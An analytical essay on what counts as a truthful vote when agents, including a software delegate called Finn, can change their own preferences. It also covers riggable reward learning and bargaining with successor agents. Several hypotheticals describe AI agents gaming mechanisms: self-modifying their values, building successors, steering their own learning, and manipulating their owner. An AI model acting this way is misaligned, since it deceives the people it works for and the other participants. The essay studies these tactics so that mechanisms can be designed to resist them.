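If the town asks Tilda what the concert hall is worth to her, 10 is a truthful answer in the ordinary sense, because she values it at 10 now. Strategyproofness relies on the same sense, in which a report is truthful if it matches the agent's preference at the time. But the town might prefer to know what the hall was worth to her before her year of opera, or what it would be worth to her if there had been no vote to win. Each question suggests a different definition of a truthful report.

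### One ballot, five histories

Suppose Finn is a software agent that votes on the budget for its owner, Greta. On 1 January, Finn and Greta both want 60. The vote takes place on 1 June under the mean rule. Dora and Emil report 40, and the third ballot says 100, so the budget is 60. Any of these histories could lie behind that ballot:

- Finn still wants 60 and lies.
- Finn adopts an ideal of 100 in May and goes back to 60 in July.
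- Finn adopts an ideal of 100 in May and keeps it.
- In May, Finn reads a survey showing that the town's bridges are in much worse condition than anyone thought, and concludes that the town needs to spend 100. The town published the survey for reasons unrelated to the vote.
- Finn still wants 60, but in May it builds a successor that wants 100, and the successor casts the vote.

Let r be the report, T the time of the report and p_t the preference that the voting agent holds at time t. Let d be some earlier date, and let p⁰_T be the preference the agent would have held at T if the mechanism had never existed. Three possible definitions of a truthful report are then:

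```
current preference:   r = p_T
fixed date:           r = p_d,   with d earlier than T
no-vote baseline:     r = p⁰_T
```

Three other definitions are harder to write as formulas. Under the *conduct* definition, a report is truthful if it predicts the agent's later choices. Under the *endorsement* definition, it is truthful if it states a preference the agent would, after reflection, approve of having. Under the *principal* definition, a delegate's report is truthful if it matches the preference of whoever the delegate acts for.

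With 1 January as the fixed date, the definitions give these answers to the question of whether the ballot of 100 is truthful:

| Definition | Liar | Changes back | Changes for good | Learner | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed date | No | No | No | No | No answer |
| No-vote baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No answer |
| Conduct | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
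| Endorsement | No | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Principal | No | No | No | If Greta would agree | No |

Only the liar fails every test, and that result assumes Finn is content with wanting 60. The fixed date and the no-vote baseline can't be applied to the successor, because it didn't exist in January and wouldn't exist now without the vote.

### What Finn wants now and what it wanted in January

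The current-preference definition is the least demanding for a designer. Checking a report would require inspecting the agent's present state, but a strategyproof rule makes this unnecessary because it already gives agents a reason to report what they want now. The definition is also the easiest to game, since Finn can change its ideal a minute before voting. This raises the budget from 46.7 to 60 and leaves Dora and Emil worse off, but under this definition they can't complain that anyone lied.

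A fixed date rules out changes made in May, but the designer then needs a reliable record of what each agent wanted on 1 January. This is hard to get from people, because someone who expects the record to matter may lie when making it. Finn is software, so the designer could save a copy on that date and let the copy vote.

A strategyproof rule does not enforce the fixed-date definition. Suppose the town uses the median rule, Dora reports 40 and Emil reports 80. Finn's ideal was 60 in January but is now 100. The budget will be 60 if Finn reports 60, and 80 if it reports 100. Finn prefers 80, so it has a reason to report 100, even though the fixed-date definition requires it to report 60. The designer has to enforce that definition by other means, such as using the saved copy.

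A fixed date mainly harms people who honestly learn something after it. If the January copy votes, the mean rule sets the budget at 46.7, although Finn now has good evidence that the town needs to spend 100. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers train a therapy chatbot on what its user, Charlie, wants at the start. If Charlie initially approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

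But the earlier preference sometimes seems to deserve some weight. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she then tells it to forget that and order fast food, it isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow.

One way to protect learners is to fix an agent's values at the earlier date but let its beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences distinguishes changes in what people value from changes that follow from new beliefs. For example, someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they think it prevents cavities may drop the preference if they stop believing this, although they dislike cavities as much as ever. In a model that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1977, an agent's evaluation of each complete possible world stays fixed, and new information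 only rules some of these worlds out. The corresponding definition of truthfulness is

```
r = p_d, given everything the agent has learned since d
```

To apply this definition, the designer could show the survey to the January copy of Finn and ask what budget it wants. If the copy says 100, a ballot of 100 is truthful for the Finn that learned from the survey. The same ballot is not truthful for a Finn that simply adopted 100 as its ideal, because that Finn has learned nothing that would have led the copy to want 100.

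This repair works only if one can tell learning from a change in values. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and information, can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. If so, nearly any change could pass as learning, and Tilda could claim that she had only learned how good opera is. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that belief-based models can represent every change of preference, because they operate under fairly strict constraints.

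An agent can also change its preferences before the date. If the town announces in December that it will use everyone's preferences on 1 January, Finn can adopt its new ideal on 31 December. The town would do better to choose a date before anyone knew about the vote, but an agent that expects occasional votes may still prepare for one. Suppose an ideal of 100 would gain Finn 13.3 if the vote takes place, but lose it 5 in other decisions whether or not it does. Finn then gains on average by changing early if the chance of a vote is above 5/13.3, or about 38%. With an earlier date, Finn has to live with its new ideal for longer and knows less about what Dora and Emil will want.

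### What Finn would have wanted without a vote

Under the no-vote baseline, an agent passes or fails based on why its preference changed, not when. The learner passes because the survey would have appeared and persuaded Finn even without the vote. An agent that adopts a preference because of the vote fails, however early it does so.

Because Finn is software, the designer can estimate what would have happened without the vote. The designer could keep a copy of Finn that never hears about the vote, let it carry on with Finn's other work, and ask it on 1 June what budget it wants. This requires running a second agent for five months, and chance events could make the two agents differ for reasons unrelated to the vote.

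This definition is unfair to voters who learn something because there is a vote. If Finn read the survey only to vote responsibly, then without a vote it would have ignored the survey and still wanted 60, so its well-informed ballot would count as untruthful. The designer could instead compare Finn with a copy that knows about the vote but also knows that its own ballot won't count. This copy hears the public debate and has no reason to change itself strategically, but it also has less reason to read the survey.

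Finn could game the baseline by arranging for something else to change its mind. Suppose Finn subscribes in May to a newsletter that always calls for more spending, and by June Finn wants 100. If the designer sends the copy everything Finn reads, reading the newsletter will change the copy's mind too, and Finn's ballot will look truthful. If the copy chooses its own reading, it won't subscribe, and the comparison will reveal what Finn did. A good baseline therefore has to keep outside events the same without copying the agent's own choices.

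### Learning and steering

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, make this distinction precise for AI systems that learn their own reward function, the measure of success they try to maximise, while they are already acting on it. They call the learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions affect only what it knows about those facts. If R is a possible reward function and the history is everything the agent has done and seen, this means that

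```
P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)
```

where the sum runs over all the environments the agent might be in.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent suggests. Banking is easier, so the child expects to score 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the child learns the same fact by asking either one. But if the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother amounts to choosing to be a banker. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*.

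A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 5 points by asking the mother. The child will still ask her, since 10 − 5 is more than 1. But the 5 points are a pure loss under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's.

Between these extremes, suppose each parent's answer is like a separate fair coin toss. The child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks, so its choice of parent doesn't change the odds. Armstrong and colleagues call this *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the child's goal still depends on which of them it asked, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

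Their chess example shows that this weaker property isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets the goal of winning with its own colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance of wanting white to win is 50% either way, but the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

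A designer who checks only whether agents' preferences drift in one direction on average could miss the same kind of manipulation. Finn might want more spending whenever a higher report would help it and less whenever a lower one would, with no overall trend.

Armstrong and colleagues also offer a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. It uses the reward function the agent would have learned by following some default behavior. For Finn, the default might be its usual reading, without the newsletter. Somebody still has to choose the default, and one under which Finn reads nothing would wrong the learner again.

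### Judging a ballot by what comes later

The conduct definition applies the earlier test for genuine change to a ballot. It suits functionalism, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia article's name for the view that preferences are whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. On one version, a preference is real if the best theory of a human's, animal's or machine's behaviour requires it. Philosophers who think of preferences as states of mind, and deny that machines have them, can still accept that a ballot predicts a machine's choices well or badly.

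To apply this definition, a designer needs to observe choices made after the vote is over. One solution is to take a deposit from each voter and return it after a year if the voter's choices have matched the ballot. This would deter Finn from lying and from changing back in July. But if Finn had adopted an ideal of 100, the deposit would also be a reason to keep it, which Dora and Emil don't want.

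The definition wrongly counts honest voters as untruthful if they later change their minds. If the town publishes the survey in July, a Finn that honestly voted for 60 in June will act in August as though it had wanted 100 all along. The designer could again ask what the earlier Finn would have wanted given the new facts, but would then have to distinguish learning from other changes again. Finn could also game the definition by acting consistently with its vote until the year is up, or by avoiding decisions that would reveal its real preference.

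The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman whose later conduct exposes an adopted preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, the salesman makes himself like the useless extras his company sells, because this helps him sell them. When the company lays him off and offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers why he came to like them and decides not to act on the preference. Millgram concludes that he never genuinely desired them. To acquire such a desire at will, he would have had to forget how he did it, or take on the other commitments that normally come with it.

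### Preferences about preferences

The salesman seems not to approve of his own preference. Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 essay on free will, described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt used the term *second-order volition* for a desire about which desire should move one to act. Amartya Sen proposed a related idea, that people can rank whole preference rankings as well as outcomes. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) illustrates this with someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. Such a person may choose the vegetarian dish because they want to be someone who chooses it, even though they would rather eat the lamb.

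Suppose a canteen asks its customers to choose between lentils and lamb, and this person votes for lentils. The vote is a misreport by the current-preference definition, at least if their liking for lamb counts as their preference. It is truthful by the endorsement definition, which seems closer to how most people would describe it.

The definition is less helpful for Finn. Frankfurt also imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. A Finn that plans to change back in July is similar. In May, it wants to have an ideal of 100 because this will be useful, but it doesn't want the new ideal to guide the rest of its life. By its original second-order preferences, the ballot is untruthful. But if Finn also edits those preferences so that it approves of wanting 100, the ballot becomes truthful. This is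 why the table entry is "depends". Adding a third or fourth level of preferences wouldn't help, since Finn could edit those too.

It is also hard to find out what people endorse. Sen thought that we can't learn this from choices alone and also need introspection and discussion. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) works out what choices do reveal if people act on both their own interests and a "metaranking", Sen's term for what they would like their preference to be. If someone picks x over y, at least one of the two must favour x, but the choice doesn't show which. A person may pick the lentils because they like them, because they think they should, or both.

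In *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025) use a person's own ranking to calculate how that person would rank other rankings, instead of asking them directly. The simplest method counts the pairs that two rankings put in a different order. For someone who ranks a first, b second and c third, the ranking b, a, c has one disagreement and c, b, a has three. Nana Noumi and colleagues allow some disagreements to count for more than others.

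They use this to study agents who want the group's overall ranking to be close to their own. They consider rules that compare options two at a time, where more support for an option never takes a win away from it. All such rules are strategyproof for these agents exactly when an agent who is indifferent between two options dislikes the group ranking one above the other as much as the group leaving them uncompared.

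But their method can't supply an independent test of sincerity. A ranking has no disagreements with itself, so each person's own ranking always comes first. An adopter's new ranking would therefore count as endorsed as soon as they adopted it, so the endorsement definition would give the same answers as the current-preference definition.

A designer could instead use the informed and considered preferences that Harsanyi favoured, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from people's actual preferences and circumstances. Replacing people's ballots with the ones they supposedly ought to have cast would also risk wronging those who know what they want.

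### Successors and the people they act for

The successor's ballot is truthful under both the definition based on current preferences and the one based on later conduct, because the successor wants 100 and always has. It is not truthful under the principal definition, because the successor acts for Finn, Finn acts for Greta, and Greta wants 60.

To use this definition, a designer has to know who the principal is and what she wants. Greta could lie about what she wants, but a strategyproof rule gives her no reason to. The definition could be unfair to a delegate that has interests of its own and no other way to express them. It could also be unfair to Greta if it held Finn to her exact words. If she hasn't read the survey but would want 100 after reading it, she would presumably want Finn to vote for 100. Finn could game the definition by persuading Greta to want 100 for bad reasons, much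 as the system in the earlier example turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Finn's ballot would then match her preference.

The same idea comes up in bargaining. In *Abadarian Trades*, Udell (2022) suggests how to divide the gains from a trade when people may disagree about what is fair. You always accept fair offers but accept unfair ones only some of the time, so that the other side can't expect to gain by making them. In the comments on the post, Tom Shlomi gives an example where a fair deal would give each side $10. If the other side offers you $4 and keeps $15, you accept with a probability slightly below two thirds, so that on average it gets slightly less than $10.

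Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether an opponent could exploit this by choosing a utility function that makes an unfair deal look fair. Shlomi replied that every method that always reaches an efficient deal is open to lies about utility, and that successor agents pose a similar problem. He proposed bargaining with a successor as though it had its creator's utility function, and with a self-modified agent as though it still had its original one.

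Suppose two traders have $20 to divide and each values every dollar equally. One sends a successor that values no deal as much as getting $14. Nash's rule then splits only the remaining $6 evenly, so the successor gets $17 and the other trader gets $3. If the other trader instead uses the creator's utility function, the fair split is $10 each. When the successor demands $17, the other trader accepts with a probability just below 10/17, or about 59%. On average the successor gets slightly less than $10, so the creator gains nothing by building it.

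This works only as a deterrent. Once the successor exists, it will refuse $10, and the trader who follows the policy gets $3 about 59% of the time, for an average of $1.76. Always accepting would bring in $3. A commenter called Dagon objects to Udell's original proposal on similar grounds, arguing that committing to one's own idea of fairness is only an attempt to win the race to commit first and doesn't prevent that race. If the other side has already committed to a different split, a trade that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen.

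An agent's past self or other agents may have modified its values, and Shlomi considers bargaining under uncertainty about such changes an important open problem. Kokotajlo was mostly concerned with cases in which everyone can read everyone else's mind. Shlomi answered that successors and self-modifying agents would still cause problems, for the same reason that a perfect lie detector doesn't protect the mean rule. If agents could also see each other's histories, Shlomi would expect existing bargaining theory to work well, provided that they tried to bargain well. Kokotajlo imagines a French and a Russian AI that can each reconstruct in detail how the other came about, including all its predecessors.

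Even complete histories might not be enough. Shlomi points out that a fair deal can depend on what the agents would have done in situations that never arose, which is often hard to verify. The no-vote baseline has the same weakness.

Treating every modified agent as though it were unmodified has a further drawback, because some modifications benefit everyone. For example, Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that gives itself an aversion to breaking promises so that Alice will help it. If Alice still judges the AI by its original utility function, she has no reason to trust it.

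However, Alice could use the AI's present utility function to predict whether it will keep an agreement, and its original one to decide how large a share of the gains is fair. An AI that became trustworthy would then benefit from being trusted, but one that became harder to please would not get a larger share.

### Asking only that the rule give no reason to change

A designer could avoid choosing a definition of truthfulness by requiring nothing of the reports, and only that agents have no reason, judged by their original preferences, to adopt different ones. Every strategyproof rule already meets this requirement, without saved copies or imaginary histories. This holds even for the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, which can make any change at any time, so it also holds for agents with fewer ways to change themselves.

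Commitment-proofness is a weaker version of the requirement, for costly changes that agents judge by their new preferences. The rule that anticipates agents' changes and makes them in advance is another attempt to meet the requirement. But few rules satisfy the full requirement, and it doesn't help with agents that have changed for other reasons, such as to impress someone who can see the change.

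The requirement also allows some bad results. Suppose Dora and Emil want 40, Finn wants 60, and all three report 100 under the median rule. The budget is 100, and it stays there if only one of them switches to an honest report, because the other two reports are still 100. None of them has a reason to change their report, although all three would be much better off if they were all honest. Strategyproofness guarantees only that honesty is never worse than lying, and here it is no better. A norm of reporting one's current preference would solve the problem, because honest reports lead to a budget of 40.

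Such a norm isn't enough if the three have genuinely adopted ideals of 100. Their reports are then honest and the budget is 100, which is terrible by their original preferences. If only one of them went back to their original ideal, the budget wouldn't change. At least two would have to do so to return the budget to 40, and they would need a norm that refers to what they wanted before.

Without an account of sincerity, ballots would also lose much of their value as information. If the other two reports are both 40, the median rule sets the budget at 40 whatever Finn reports, so a report of 100 doesn't affect the outcome. But it would mislead an official who used the ballots to plan next year's roads, or a researcher who wanted to know whether the town was divided. Without such an account, nobody could say that Finn had done anything wrong. The rule gives Finn no incentive to report honestly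 in this case, so honesty has to come from something like a commitment to it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* includes telling the truth among the ordinary activities that narrow self-interest can't fully explain.

### Agents with no earlier preference to return to

The definitions that look backwards assume there is a preference to find, but the evidence on language models suggests there may not be one. Suppose the January copy of Finn asks for 50 if the question mentions taxes and 70 if it mentions roads. The fixed-date definition then gives two answers. Averaging them gives 60, which Finn didn't want under either wording. The no-vote baseline has the same problem, and without a vote Finn might not have had any view about the budget.

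The current-preference definition still gives an answer, but that answer depends on whoever words the ballot. The conduct definition can do a little better. If Finn goes on to choose about 50 when taxes come up and about 70 when roads do, a report with both numbers would predict its choices well, although the usual ballot has room for only one.

Endorsement could work if Finn had a settled view about which of its inclinations it should follow. Frankfurt called a creature a *wanton* if it has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. A wanton has no endorsed preference to report, and some software agents may be wantons.

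The principal definition doesn't require Finn to have a stable preference. If Greta wants 60, a truthful ballot is 60, however the question affects Finn. Only this one of the six definitions works without difficulty for a delegate without settled preferences, but it moves the problem to Greta, whose preferences may also be unstable.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity makes the principal and fixed-date definitions more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Parfit sees a person as a succession of overlapping selves, connected to varying degrees by memory, character and interests. On this view, insisting on Finn's January ideal means treating the June Finn as a delegate of the January one. Greta's ownership gives Finn a reason to act for Greta, but it is less clear why an agent with no owner should act for an earlier self with which it now has little in common.

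If such an agent also has no settled preferences, no second-order volitions and no consistent pattern of later choices, its ballot is neither true nor false in any useful sense, but a strategyproof rule will still count it. If Dora reports 40 and Emil reports 80, the median rule will set the budget at the agent's report, which is 50 or 70 depending on whether the ballot paper mentioned taxes or roads.
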